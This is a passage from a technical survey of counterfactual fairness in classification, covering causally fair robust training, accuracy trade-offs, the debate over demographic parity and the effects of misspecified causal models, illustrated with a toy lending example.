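For a linear classifier with log loss, the duality theorem gives the worst case a simple form. The number $\lambda$ in the theorem acts as a price per unit of distance. With a linear score $\theta \cdot v$, moving a person by one unit can raise their loss by at most $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$, and by almost that much once the prediction is badly wrong. At any lower price, moving someone further and further away yields an unlimited gain. At a price of $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ or more, nobody gains by moving. The price that gives the smallest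 total is therefore exactly $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$, and the worst average loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(v_i, y_i, \theta) \;+\; \rho\,\lVert\theta\rVert_*.$$

Protecting against every nearby distribution thus amounts to penalising large weights, so training doesn't need to search for the worst one. Statisticians have long used such penalties to prevent overfitting.

The causally fair version changes the distance. It measures movement in the noise terms and makes a switch between twins free. Write $v^{(a)}_\delta$ for the twin with attribute value $a$ after a shift of $\delta$ in their noise terms. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the worst average loss is then

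$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{a}\,\sup_{\delta}\Big[\ell\big(v^{(a)}_{i,\delta}, y_i, \theta\big) - \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert\Big]\Big\}.$$

Each person can first become any of their twins at no cost and then move further at the price $\lambda$.

The shared budget and the fixed radius are closely related. Ehyaei and colleagues show that the worst distribution can be approximated by splitting each of the $N$ people into $K$ equal copies and moving the copies within the budget. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/(NK)$.

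### Worst-twin loss plus a penalty

When the causal model and the classifier are both linear, the argument about prices works as before, with the weights on the noise terms in place of $\theta$. Let $\kappa$ be the vector of those weights. For log loss and an attribute with finitely many values, the causally fair worst case is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{a}\,\ell\big(v_i^{(a)}, y_i, \theta\big) \;+\; \rho\,\lVert\kappa\rVert_*.$$

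This is the objective of counterfactually robust optimisation plus a penalty on large weights. Similar formulas hold for hinge loss and several regression losses. For squared error with a budget on the average squared distance, the objective is the square of the sum of the penalty and the square root of the worst-twin loss.

In the toy model, substituting the equations into a linear score gives

$$\theta_a a + \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 = (\theta_a + 2\theta_1 - \theta_2)\,a + (\theta_1 - \theta_2)\,U_1 + \theta_2\,U_2.$$

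The coefficient of $a$ is the gap between twins, and $\kappa = (\theta_1 - \theta_2,\ \theta_2)$. The table compares three classifiers over the whole population, with a budget of $\rho = 0.05$.

| Score | Gap between twins | $\lVert\kappa\rVert_*$ | Average worst-twin loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.816 | 0.866 |
| $-a + x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 0.590 | 0.640 |
| The same score for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.674 | 0.674 |

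The scores $x_1 + x_2$ and $-a + x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$ use the noise terms in the same way, so they have the same penalty and only the twin term separates them. A method that added the penalty to the ordinary loss would select $x_1 + x_2$, which fits the recorded labels better.

The penalty discourages some ways of treating twins alike. For example, the score $x_1 + 2x_2$ treats twins alike without using $A$. It has $\kappa = (-1, 2)$ and a penalty of $2.24\rho$, partly because it relies on the irrelevant $U_1$.

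The budget has to be small, because once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.19, the best linear classifier for the toy model gives everyone the same score. This happens even though a budget of 0.19 limits the average shift to less than a fifth of a noise term's standard deviation, because the worst distribution can use the budget to move a few people very far. For the same reason, the shared budget is stricter than a fixed radius of the same size. For example, the twin who repaid and scores −0.5 on $x_1 + x_2$ has a loss of 0.974. Within a radius of 0.05, that loss can rise to 1.005, whereas a shared budget of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the average loss and so raises a loss of 0.974 to 1.024.

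### Curved models

For other causal models and classifiers, there is usually no exact formula, but Ehyaei and colleagues derive an approximation for small budgets. If $\rho$ limits the root-mean-square distance, the worst case is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{a}\,\ell\big(v_i^{(a)}, y_i, \theta\big) \;+\; \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{a}\,\big\lVert\nabla_u\,\ell\big(v_i^{(a)}, y_i, \theta\big)\big\rVert_*^2}\,,$$

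with an error that they put at the order of $\rho^2$. The loss must be smooth and the noise terms must have a limited range. The ingredients are those of CAPIFY, but the theorem supplies the weight on the gradient term, and the gradient is the steepest among a person's twins instead of the recorded person's own.

The formula takes the largest loss and the steepest gradient separately, and they may belong to different twins. Suppose one twin has a loss of 1 and a gradient of 0.1, and the other has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 2. For a small budget $\rho$, the worst case is a small change to the twin with the larger loss, which gives a loss of about $1 + 0.1\rho$, but the formula gives $1 + 2\rho$. The formula is exact to first order if the twin with the largest loss also has the steepest gradient, as happens with log loss when the model and the score are linear. Otherwise it is an upper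 bound, which can still serve as a training objective but penalises steep gradients that do not contribute to the worst case.

### Results for the distributional version

Ehyaei and colleagues compared the causally fair method with ordinary and adversarial training, again over 100 seeds. This time every classifier was a logistic regression. Each cell gives accuracy, then the twin flip rate.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Causally fair robust training |
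|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 79%, 2% | 79%, 4% | 73%, 0% |
| COMPAS | 68%, 22% | 67%, 16% | 66%, 1% |
| Toy lending model | 69%, 38% | 67%, 19% | 66%, 3% |

The COMPAS result is the most encouraging in either set of experiments. The method removed nearly all of the flips and lost two points of accuracy, whereas CAPIFY lost five. On the toy model, the method left few flips and came within about two and a half points of the best rule that treats twins alike.

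On Adult, the method seems to give up too much accuracy for a small gain. Ordinary logistic regression had a twin flip rate of only 2%, and removing those flips lowered accuracy by six points. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn \$50,000 or less. Unless the researchers changed that proportion when they prepared the data, a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time and would never give twins different predictions. The robust classifier was right 73% of the time. The researchers report no Matthews coefficient for these experiments, so it is hard to tell how well the classifier could still distinguish high earners from low earners.

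The method also gained little on Adult by the broader measure. At a radius of 0.05, the share of people whose widened set included somebody who got a different decision fell only from 5% to 4%, because small changes alone reversed slightly more decisions than before.

The baseline for Adult also differs between the two sets of experiments. Ordinary training produced 18% flips with a neural network in the CAPIFY experiments and 2% with logistic regression here, at almost the same accuracy. The researchers may have fitted the causal models differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a bank in this position should probably try a simpler classifier before a new training method.

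For Adult and COMPAS, the researchers measured fairness with the same fitted causal model that supplied the training distance, so a low twin flip rate shows only that the method treated the twins it was given alike. Their theory includes a bound for an estimated distance, but the bound requires the estimate to approach the true distance as the data grow.

### Keeping the structural equations

A Wasserstein budget can still allow populations that the causal model rules out. In the toy model, the worst distribution might raise $U_2$ only for people with a high $U_1$. High earners would then have more savings relative to their debts than the equation for $X_2$ predicts, and the noise terms would no longer be independent. Training a classifier to handle such populations may reduce its accuracy for no benefit.

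*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) removes these populations. Its structural causal ambiguity set contains only distributions that the original structural equations could generate from independent noise terms. The distribution of each noise term may change, but the equations stay the same. When people move from the old distribution to the new one, each noise term has to move independently of the others. In the toy model, for example, incomes could become more unequal, but a rise in income would still lower $X_2$ by the same amount.

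Earlier work by Cheridito and Eckstein preserves only the causal graph, so their set includes populations in which an effect has a different strength, such as one where $X_2 = A - 0.5X_1 + U_2$. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, for any given radius, their set lies inside the graph-based one, which lies inside the ordinary Wasserstein set. The worst-case loss over their set is therefore no higher than over either of the larger sets.

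To see how much it falls, they simulated a model in which age affects education, with both variables standardised. The worst-case average squared difference between age and education was larger for the graph-based set, by 5.5% at a radius of 0.1 and by 29.6% at a radius of 0.4. For the squared sum, it was never more than 2% larger. These figures are rough because the researchers had no direct way to compute the graph-based distance and instead searched 10,000 randomly generated distributions for each set.

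The structural equations also help with choosing the radius, which should be large enough for the set to contain the true distribution. With ordinary Wasserstein distance and many features, the required radius shrinks very slowly as the amount of data grows. With six features, as in the Adult model, and a budget on the average distance, a hundred times more data reduces the radius by a factor of about 2.2. With the structural set, it reduces the radius by a factor of 10, however many features there are.

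The gain comes from combining noise values from different applicants. 100 applicants supply 100 values of $U_1$ and 100 values of $U_2$, which make 10,000 possible pairs. If the noise terms are independent, each pair gives a plausible applicant. If something outside the model affected both income and savings, the noise terms would be related and many of these applicants would be unrealistic.

Enforcing exact independence makes the distance hard to compute, so Ehyaei and colleagues also offer a relaxed version that penalises dependent movements instead of forbidding them. With no penalty, this version is the ordinary Wasserstein distance, and it approaches the structural distance as the penalty grows. An iterative algorithm can compute the relaxed distance. The team does not yet have a duality theorem for the structural set. Such a theorem would turn the worst case over the set into something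 a training program could minimise efficiently. They also leave applications to fairness for later work.

Such an application would need care, because independence conflicts with worst-twin training, which chooses each person's twin separately, depending on their label. If changes to $A$ had to be independent of people's other noise terms and of their labels, the worst case could only change the proportions of the two sexes. For the bank that approves everyone with $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, the error rate would be 33.9% with everyone's attribute set to 0 and 33.3% with everyone's set to 1, so the worst case would be 33.9%, compared with a worst-twin error of 50.7% for the same rule.

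## What equal treatment of twins costs in accuracy and group fairness

In the toy lending model, the best rule that treats twins alike is wrong 31.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the best rule overall. The robust methods of Ehyaei and colleagues lost two to six points of accuracy on Adult and COMPAS, but some of that loss probably came from their smoothing penalties. Zhou and colleagues work out how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable.

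### The unavoidable loss

Their result assumes that the sensitive attribute is independent of the noise terms, and that a person's features and attribute together determine that person's noise terms. Both assumptions hold in the toy model. Under them, the most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is the same weighted average that a flexible model learns from the worst-twin loss. It takes the most accurate prediction for each twin, ignoring fairness, and weights it by how common that twin's attribute value is. Averaging needs no special training, because a bank can run a finished classifier on an applicant and her twins and combine the outputs. If the twins are correct, the combined prediction is the same for all of them, however bad the classifier is.

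For log loss, the gap between the expected loss $R_{\text{fair}}$ of this predictor and the lowest possible loss $R^*$ is

$$R_{\text{fair}} - R^* = I(A; Y \mid U).$$

The right side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ when a person's noise terms are already known. If the attribute has no effect on the outcome once the noise terms are fixed, as in the red-car insurer example, there is no loss of accuracy. For squared error and a two-valued attribute, the loss of accuracy is the variance of $A$ times the average squared difference between the twins' expected outcomes.

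Take the applicants with $U_2 = -0.5$, whose chances of repaying are 0.378 if $A = 0$ and 0.622 if $A = 1$. Accurate predictions give both groups an expected log loss of

$$-0.378 \log 0.378 - 0.622 \log 0.622 = 0.663.$$

The fair prediction is 0.5 for everyone, with a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$, so equal treatment raises the loss by 0.030. Across all applicants, the expected loss rises by 0.024, from 0.566 to 0.590. Predicting the overall repayment rate for everyone would give a loss of 0.674, so the fair predictor keeps a little over three quarters of the reduction in loss that comes from using the applications.

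Equal treatment raises the expected loss by different amounts in the two groups. If 80% of applicants had $A = 0$, the shared prediction at $U_2 = -0.5$ would be 0.427. The expected loss would rise by 0.005 for people with $A = 0$ and by 0.077 for people with $A = 1$, because the shared prediction would be much further from the smaller group's true chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested the averaging method on four simulated datasets, with linear or cubic effects and numerical or yes-or-no outcomes. They compared it with predicting from the noise terms alone, and with a method by Zuo and colleagues that also uses the average of the two twins' features. Given the true twins, all three methods treated twins identically, and averaging had the lowest error. This was probably because its underlying predictor could use $A$, which makes outcomes easier to predict from a limited sample. The theorem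 does not explain the advantage, since with unlimited data a flexible predictor given only the noise terms would learn the same average. Averaging still had the lowest error when the researchers added random errors to the twins.

On the simulated law school records, where the attribute was gender and the outcome was the first-year grade, they also mixed each fair predictor with an ordinary one in varying proportions. A bank could adjust the mixture to choose its own trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment of twins, which worst-twin training doesn't allow. For squared error, an equal mixture halves the gap between twins but adds only a quarter of the error that the fair predictor alone would add, because the added error grows with the square of the fair predictor's share. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists averaging among the existing ways to make single predictions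 fair, and extends the fairness requirement to methods that output a set of likely outcomes.

### Removing effects one path at a time

The price can be higher if a regulator objects to each causal path separately. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, split the extra loss into a part for each path. In their linear example, the attribute $A$ is a fair coin flip and affects the outcome both directly and through a feature $W$:

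$$W = \beta A + \varepsilon_W, \qquad Y = \alpha A + \gamma W + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Suppose all three coefficients and the variance of $\varepsilon_W$ are 1, and the predictor can include a constant. Removing only the direct effect, with the predictor $W + 0.5$, raises the mean squared error by 0.25. Removing the direct and indirect effects separately means ignoring $W$, which raises the error by 2. The predictor $W - A + 1$ also treats twins alike, because its direct effect of −1 cancels the indirect effect of +1, but it raises the error by only 1. Half of the error added by the strictest rule in this example therefore comes from forbidding this cancellation, which the toy bank's best linear fair score uses.

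On several real datasets, Plečko and Bareinboim find that causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They also note that some European Court of Justice rulings have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as justification for a practice that disadvantages one group.

### Costs measured on biased data

All of these figures compare predictions with the recorded outcomes. Anthis and Veitch showed that, for some kinds of selection, the fair predictor can be the most accurate in an unbiased population even though it scores worse on the biased data. They tested this on Adult with an invented attribute $A$ that they assigned by coin flip. For most people with $A = 1$ they changed the recorded race to "Other", so $A$ affected a feature but not income. They made three biased copies of the data, trained on each, and tested on both the biased and the unbiased data. Their fair predictor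 averages an ordinary classifier's outputs with $A$ set to each value.

| Source of bias | Biased data: ordinary | Biased data: fair | Unbiased data: ordinary | Unbiased data: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Entry depends on outcome and attribute | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Entry depends on features and attribute | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

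When the labels are wrong, accuracy appears to fall by almost six points but actually rises by nearly two, although a classifier trained on correct labels would have reached 86.7%. When entry depends on features, fairness doesn't reduce accuracy in either population.

The experiment's design favours fairness. Anthis and Veitch assume that the link between attribute and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that once $A$ is known, only the part of the features that $A$ does not affect carries information about $Y$. The toy lending model does not meet this assumption, because $A$ does raise the chance of repaying. A bank lending under the conditions that produced the records would therefore see the full 0.024 drop in accuracy. For a real bank, the link may be partly spurious and partly real, and the bank's records will not show how much of the measured drop would disappear on unbiased data.

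### When equal treatment of twins brings group fairness

Anthis and Veitch also ask which group criterion, if any, goes with counterfactual fairness. The answer depends on the paths in the causal graph, which are chains of arrows followed in either direction. A path is unblocked if it makes the variables at its ends statistically dependent. Let $X^{\perp}$ be the part of the features that $A$ does not affect. Under their assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to

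- demographic parity if no unblocked path connects $X^{\perp}$ and $A$;
- equalized odds if every unblocked path between $X^{\perp}$ and $A$ passes through $Y$;
- calibration, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group, if every unblocked path between $Y$ and $A$ passes through $X^{\perp}$.

Each of the three kinds of bias matches one of the three criteria. If race affects whether police record a crime but not whether a person commits one, the criterion is demographic parity. If a hospital's data include only people who had a lab test, and both ill people and richer people are more likely to have one, wealth and illness are related within the data. But among people with the same diagnosis, wealth is unrelated to $X^{\perp}$, so the criterion is equalized odds. If people choose a bank because of their finances and their race, the criterion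 is calibration. In the experiment on the Adult dataset, the fair predictor met the matching criterion to within 0.004 in each case and missed the other two by between 0.08 and 0.82.

The equivalence also assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly by coincidence. Without this assumption, group fairness would not imply equal treatment of twins, as von Kügelgen and colleagues' coin-flip example shows.

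In the toy model, the noise terms are independent of $A$, so fairness between twins implies demographic parity but not the other two criteria.

| | $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, $A = 0$ | $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, $A = 1$ | $U_2 > -0.5$, $A = 0$ | $U_2 > -0.5$, $A = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50.0% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Approved, among people who would repay | 67.5% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 79.2% |
| Approved, among people who would default | 32.5% | 67.5% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
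| Repaid, among people approved | 67.5% | 75.7% | 61.0% | 79.8% |

Switching to the rule that treats twins alike closes a 34-point gap in approval rates. The equalized odds gap shrinks from 35 points to 8 and changes direction, so people with $A = 0$ now have the higher approval rates. But the gap in repayment rates among approved applicants grows from 8 points to 19. An auditor who compared only the two groups' repayment rates among approved applicants would therefore prefer the rule that treats twins differently.

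Even demographic parity can fail if the features include something correlated with $A$ but not caused by it, such as hair length in Jung and colleagues' photographs.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal definition adds little to a simple comparison of groups. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if its latent variables, the counterpart of the noise terms, are independent of the attribute. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions for this result in an appendix. The result can fail when the latent variables depend on the attribute. If the women in a dataset happen to be younger than the men, a predictor based on age alone treats twins alike but gives the two sexes different average scores.

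The dispute is over the other direction, whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define the latent variable to be that predictor's own output. The output is independent of the attribute, as a latent variable should be. In this invented model, intervening on the attribute leaves the output unchanged, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.

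Ricardo Silva, a co-author of the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that this treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. His counterexample has a single feature, with potential values $X_0$ and $X_1$ for the same person under the two values of $A$. Both are normally distributed, with means $\mu_0, \mu_1$, standard deviations $\sigma_0, \sigma_1$ and correlation $\rho$. The predictor

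$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

compares each person with their own group, so it has the same distribution in both groups and satisfies demographic parity. But a person who scores $s$ has a twin whose score is normal with mean $\rho s$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. The two scores are certain to be equal only if $\rho = 1$, and no data can reveal $\rho$.

In the toy model, $\rho$ is 1 under the additive income equation and −1 under the reversed one. A bank that ranked applicants by income within each sex would satisfy demographic parity under both equations, but under the reversed equation an applicant and their twin would have opposite ranks.

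Silva's argument is more convincing. The theorem is correct if one is free to invent the causal model, and Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that this is their setting. But the same method could certify the coin-flip rule, which reverses every person's decision, as counterfactually fair. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning that a claim of counterfactual fairness is only as reliable as the causal model behind it. It doesn't justify inferring from a bank's group approval rates that the bank treats twins alike.

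Their experiments also support less than they claim. They predicted law students' first-year grades with an unconstrained linear model, methods from the original counterfactual fairness paper, and two simple methods that adjust each person's score for their group's distribution. They conclude that the simple methods are best on fairness, accuracy and speed. The simple methods had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, lower than the 0.936 of the method that infers a latent variable. But the method that uses regression residuals had a lower error than both simple methods, at 0.908, compared with 0.881 for the unconstrained model.

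The residual method failed a statistical test for equal score distributions, with a p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. If race and sex have no causes in the model, correct noise terms would be independent of them, so the failure suggests that the fitted equations were wrong. The sound half of the equivalence is useful here because a violation of demographic parity can reveal a wrong causal model, although satisfying parity doesn't confirm that the model is right.

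Rosenblatt and Witter also object that the causal methods reorder people within the same group. This need not happen in the toy model, since the ordinary and fair scores both rise with $U_2$. Silva adds that we should expect unstable rankings with the law school data, where even an ordinary regression puts students in a quite different order from their true grades.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, link counterfactual fairness and demographic parity more precisely. They consider students whose ability is independent of gender and can be recovered from their records, but whose coursework also depends on chance events such as a distracting neighbour. A student's twin has the same ability, but the chance events are drawn again. Counterfactual fairness then means demographic parity among students of equal ability, which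 is stricter than demographic parity overall.

The most accurate fair prediction in this setting comes from ranking a student's predicted grade among students of the same gender and ability level, then averaging the predicted grades at that rank for women and men of that ability. Suppose that, at one ability level, predicted grades are evenly spread from 60 to 80 for women and from 70 to 80 for men. A woman with a predicted 75 is at the 75th percentile for women, and a man at the same percentile has a predicted 77.5. If the groups are of equal size, both students receive 76.25. If ability fully determined the predicted grade within each group, each group would have a single predicted grade at each level, and the formula would reduce to Zhou and colleagues' weighted average.

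When Generali Lince and colleagues estimate this predictor from $n$ students, their bounds on the unfairness and the extra error both shrink roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so making the bounds ten times tighter requires about a thousand times as much data. The method also assumes a formula for recovering ability from the records, so it still makes the causal assumption that Silva insists on, but in a different place.

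### Policies that everyone would reject

A more serious objection concerns what fair decisions achieve. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants and sees their race and test score. Each stakeholder values an admission by

$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{applicant belongs to the target group}],$$

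where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight they put on diversity. Stakeholders may disagree about $\lambda$. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other affordable policy is better for all of them.

The researchers prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants and their counterfactuals that meets mild technical conditions, every counterfactually fair policy is dominated in this way. They also simulated 100,000 applicants whose race affected their educational opportunities, which in turn affected their preparation and test scores. For each causal definition they tested, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

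Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it forced the college to hold a lottery, giving every applicant the same chance of admission whatever their test score. Suppose the highest chance any applicant has is 60%, and this applicant's possible twins in the other group could have any test score. Counterfactual fairness requires the average chance over those twins to be 60% too. Since nobody has more than 60%, everyone in the other group must have exactly 60%. By the same reasoning in reverse, everyone in the first group must also have 60%.

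This argument depends on twins being random. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that if race shifted every test score by the same constant, a college could use a different cutoff for each group and still be fair. The same is true of the toy bank, where approving whenever $U_2 > -0.5$ means a cutoff of −0.5 on $x_1 + x_2$ for people with $A = 0$ and 0.5 for people with $A = 1$. Applicants at those cutoffs have a 37.8% and 62.2% chance of repaying, respectively. A lender who could approve 69.1% of applicants, and who valued lending to someone with $A = 0$ as much as an extra 24.5 percentage points of repayment chance, would choose this rule. No alternative is better for that lender, so the rule is not strongly dominated.

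Nilforoshan and colleagues think such constant shifts are rare, and they are probably right about test scores. The same problem arises in worst-twin training. If a person's twin set contained every score they might have had, treating those twins equally would again mean ignoring scores.

Silva replies that counterfactual fairness restricts predictions, while decisions can serve other aims as well. A college could predict grades fairly and then reserve places for a particular group. He thinks anyone who expects counterfactual fairness alone to produce Pareto-optimal allocations has misunderstood the definition. This answers the criticism of the definition, but once the college adds its own rules, a person and their twin may receive different decisions, and applicants care more about decisions than about predicted grades.

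The theorem also covers only stakeholders who judge a policy only by who gets in and who graduates. Someone who objects to an applicant's race changing the decision, regardless of those outcomes, may reasonably prefer the fair policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the result is not unique to causal definitions.

They would rather maximise the stakeholders' utility directly, with diversity as one of its terms. That requires estimating what each admission would lead to and agreeing on $\lambda$. A college would have to say how many graduates it would give up for a more diverse class. The toy bank's fair rule also implies an exchange rate, the 24.5 points at its cutoffs, but the bank didn't choose that rate, which comes from the causal model.

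## When the causal model or the twins are wrong

The results so far assume correct twins, but in practice twins come from a fitted model or a trained generator. They can be wrong in four main ways. The causal graph may lack an arrow or have one too many. The graph may be right but an equation wrong. A hidden common cause may influence two variables that the model treats as unrelated. Finally, a generator may change too much or too little of the input.

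The table shows each error for the toy applicant with $A = 0$, $X_1 = 1.2$ and $X_2 = -0.4$, who scores 0.8 on $x_1 + x_2$.

| Source of the twin | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_1 + X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true model | 3.2 | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wrong graph: no arrow from $A$ to $X_2$ | 3.2 | −1.9 | 1.3 |
| Wrong equation: $A$ raises income by 1, not 2 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| Hidden cause: people with $A = 1$ more often live in a rich region, so $A$ seems to raise income by 3 | 4.2 | −2.4 | 1.8 |
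| A generator that moves each feature half as far as it should | 2.2 | −0.9 | 1.3 |

With the arrow missing, a regression of $X_2$ on income alone gives a slope of −0.75 instead of −1, which is why the twin ends up at −1.9. An auditor using that graph would report that $x_1 + x_2$ differs by half a point between twins, when the true difference is a full point.

The half-way generator has a similar effect on training. The score $-0.5a + x_1 + x_2$ is equal across its twins but differs by half a point across true twins. A generator that moved features 1.5 times as far as it should would lead training to favour $-1.5a + x_1 + x_2$, which overcorrects by half a point.

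A generator can also be inaccurate because it has too little data. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025), which uses neural networks as the structural equations, warns that estimation errors from a finite sample can make the counterfactuals wrong even when the model can represent the truth.

### One wrong coefficient

Suppose the bank believes that $A$ raises income by 1, when the true effect is 2. In the assumed twins, changing $A$ from 0 to 1 raises $X_1$ by 1 and leaves $X_2$ unchanged, because the direct effect of $A$ on $X_2$ cancels its effect through income.

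The assumed twins therefore have the same score $x_2$, but the true scores are −0.4 for the applicant and −1.4 for her twin. If a rule barred the bank from using $A$, multiples of $x_2$ would be the only linear scores that passed the bank's own test. A bank that approved everyone with $x_2 > -2$, roughly where the chance of repaying passes 50%, would measure a twin flip rate of zero when the true rate was 16%.

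The score $-a + x_1 + x_2$ still equals $U_2$ despite the mistake, since $X_1 + X_2 = A + U_2$ whatever the effect of $A$ on income. But a flexible model trained on the wrong twins will not learn this score. The bank computes the noise term for income as $x_1 - a$, which averages 0 among people with $A = 0$ and 1 among people with $A = 1$. The model learns to use this supposed noise term because it contains information about $A$, which predicts repayment.

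For the true pair of twins at $(0, 0.5, -1)$ and $(1, 2.5, -2)$, the resulting predictions are 50.0% and 55.7%, compared with 37.8% and 62.2% under ordinary training. Nearly a quarter of the gap remains, and it comes from a variable that the bank thinks is free of $A$.

### Bounds on the damage

Zhou and colleagues bound the unfairness that wrong twins can cause. Suppose every generated twin lies within a distance $e$ of the true one, and the predictor $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz, so that moving an input by one unit changes the prediction by at most $L$. Then the predictions for a person and their true twin differ by at most $Le$ on average.

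The reasoning is short for a predictor that treats generated twins exactly alike. Let $v'$ be a person's true twin and $\hat{v}'$ the generated one. Since $h(v) = h(\hat{v}')$,

$$|h(v) - h(v')| = |h(\hat{v}') - h(v')| \le L\,\lVert \hat{v}' - v' \rVert \le Le.$$

Zhou and colleagues prove the bound for their averaging method and also bound the accuracy lost when the twins are wrong. For log loss, the extra loss is at most $Le$ if the score before the logistic function is $L$-Lipschitz.

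The bound can be very loose. The bank's wrong coefficient misplaces each twin by $\sqrt{2}$, and the true repayment chance has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.35, so the bound allows a gap of 50 percentage points. The actual gap after averaging is zero, because the error moves $X_1$ and $X_2$ in opposite directions and leaves their sum unchanged. For the half-way generator, the bound allows 40 points, and the running pair ends up 12 points apart. The direction of an error matters as much as its size, but $e$ measures only the size. $e$ is also the largest error for anyone, so one badly generated twin can determine its value.

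Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the twins in their simulations. The errors harmed the averaging method less when it used the best possible predictor, computed by formula, than when it used a trained one. They argue that the trained predictor had not learned to handle faulty twins. Adding generated twins to the training data can reduce this weakness.

Ehyaei and colleagues give a guarantee for causally fair robust training when the distance between people has to be estimated. It concerns the worst-case loss in the true population for a budget $\rho$. With probability at least $1 - 2t$, the trained classifier's loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most

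$$\frac{c_0 + c_1\,\rho^{1-p} + c_3\sqrt{\log(2/t)}}{\sqrt{N}} \;+\; \frac{c_2\,\rho^{1-p}}{N^{\eta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of people, and $p$ is the power to which the budget raises distances before averaging them. Each constant stands for a requirement:

- $c_0$ is 96 times a measure of how varied the losses of the candidate classifiers are. It needs a limited family of classifiers.
- $c_1 = 96\,L D^p$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the noise terms and $D$ is the largest distance between two people. It needs a smooth loss and bounded features.
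- $c_3 = 2\sqrt{2}\,M$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. It is the price of confidence, and it grows slowly as $t$ shrinks.
- $c_2 = 2p\,L D^{p-1} M_d$ covers the causal model. The estimated distance must differ from the true one by at most $M_d N^{-\eta}$ for every pair of people, with $\eta$ above zero.

The bound does not depend on the budget $\rho$ when $p = 1$, but for $p = 2$ it involves dividing by $\rho$, so a small budget makes the bound worse.

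The $c_1$ term alone is large even in the favourable case where $p$, $L$, $D$ and $M$ are all 1. With 45,000 people, about the size of the Adult dataset, it is 0.45, while the loss can be at most 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 3.7 million people.

The last term matters more here. If the equations have the right form, the estimated distance approaches the true one as the analyst fits them to more data, and the term vanishes. But if the graph lacks an arrow or a hidden cause distorts a coefficient, the estimate converges to the wrong distance, no positive $\eta$ exists and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also still assumes additive noise, so it covers uncertainty about the coefficients but not about the structure.

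### Fairness under several models at once

If nobody knows which causal model is right, one could train a classifier to be fair under all the plausible ones. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) list three things experts may disagree about: which arrows exist, how much of a variable is noise, and which effects of the attribute should count as unfair.

Exact fairness under every model soon becomes impossible for a non-constant classifier. In the toy world, suppose one expert thinks that a change in $A$ moves $(X_1, X_2)$ by $(2, -1)$ and another thinks it moves them by $(1, 0)$. The score $-a + x_1 + x_2$ is exactly fair under both models. If a third expert thinks the change is $(2, -2)$, the only linear scores that are fair under all three are constant. Russell and colleagues make the general point that each added model adds constraints, until only constant classifiers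 satisfy them all.

They therefore ask for approximate fairness. A person's prediction $f$ may differ from their twin's by up to $\varepsilon$ under each model. Where a model yields a distribution over twins instead of a single one, this has to hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Training adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for each model $j$,

$$\lambda \sum_{j} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a \ne a_i} \max\big\{0,\; \big|f(v_i) - f(v_i^{(a,j)})\big| - \varepsilon\big\},$$

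where $v_i^{(a,j)}$ is person $i$'s twin according to model $j$. Gaps below $\varepsilon$ cost nothing. The procedure tries a range of values for $\lambda$ and keeps the smallest one that meets the fairness condition. It needs twins only during training, so a bank could use the finished classifier without computing any.

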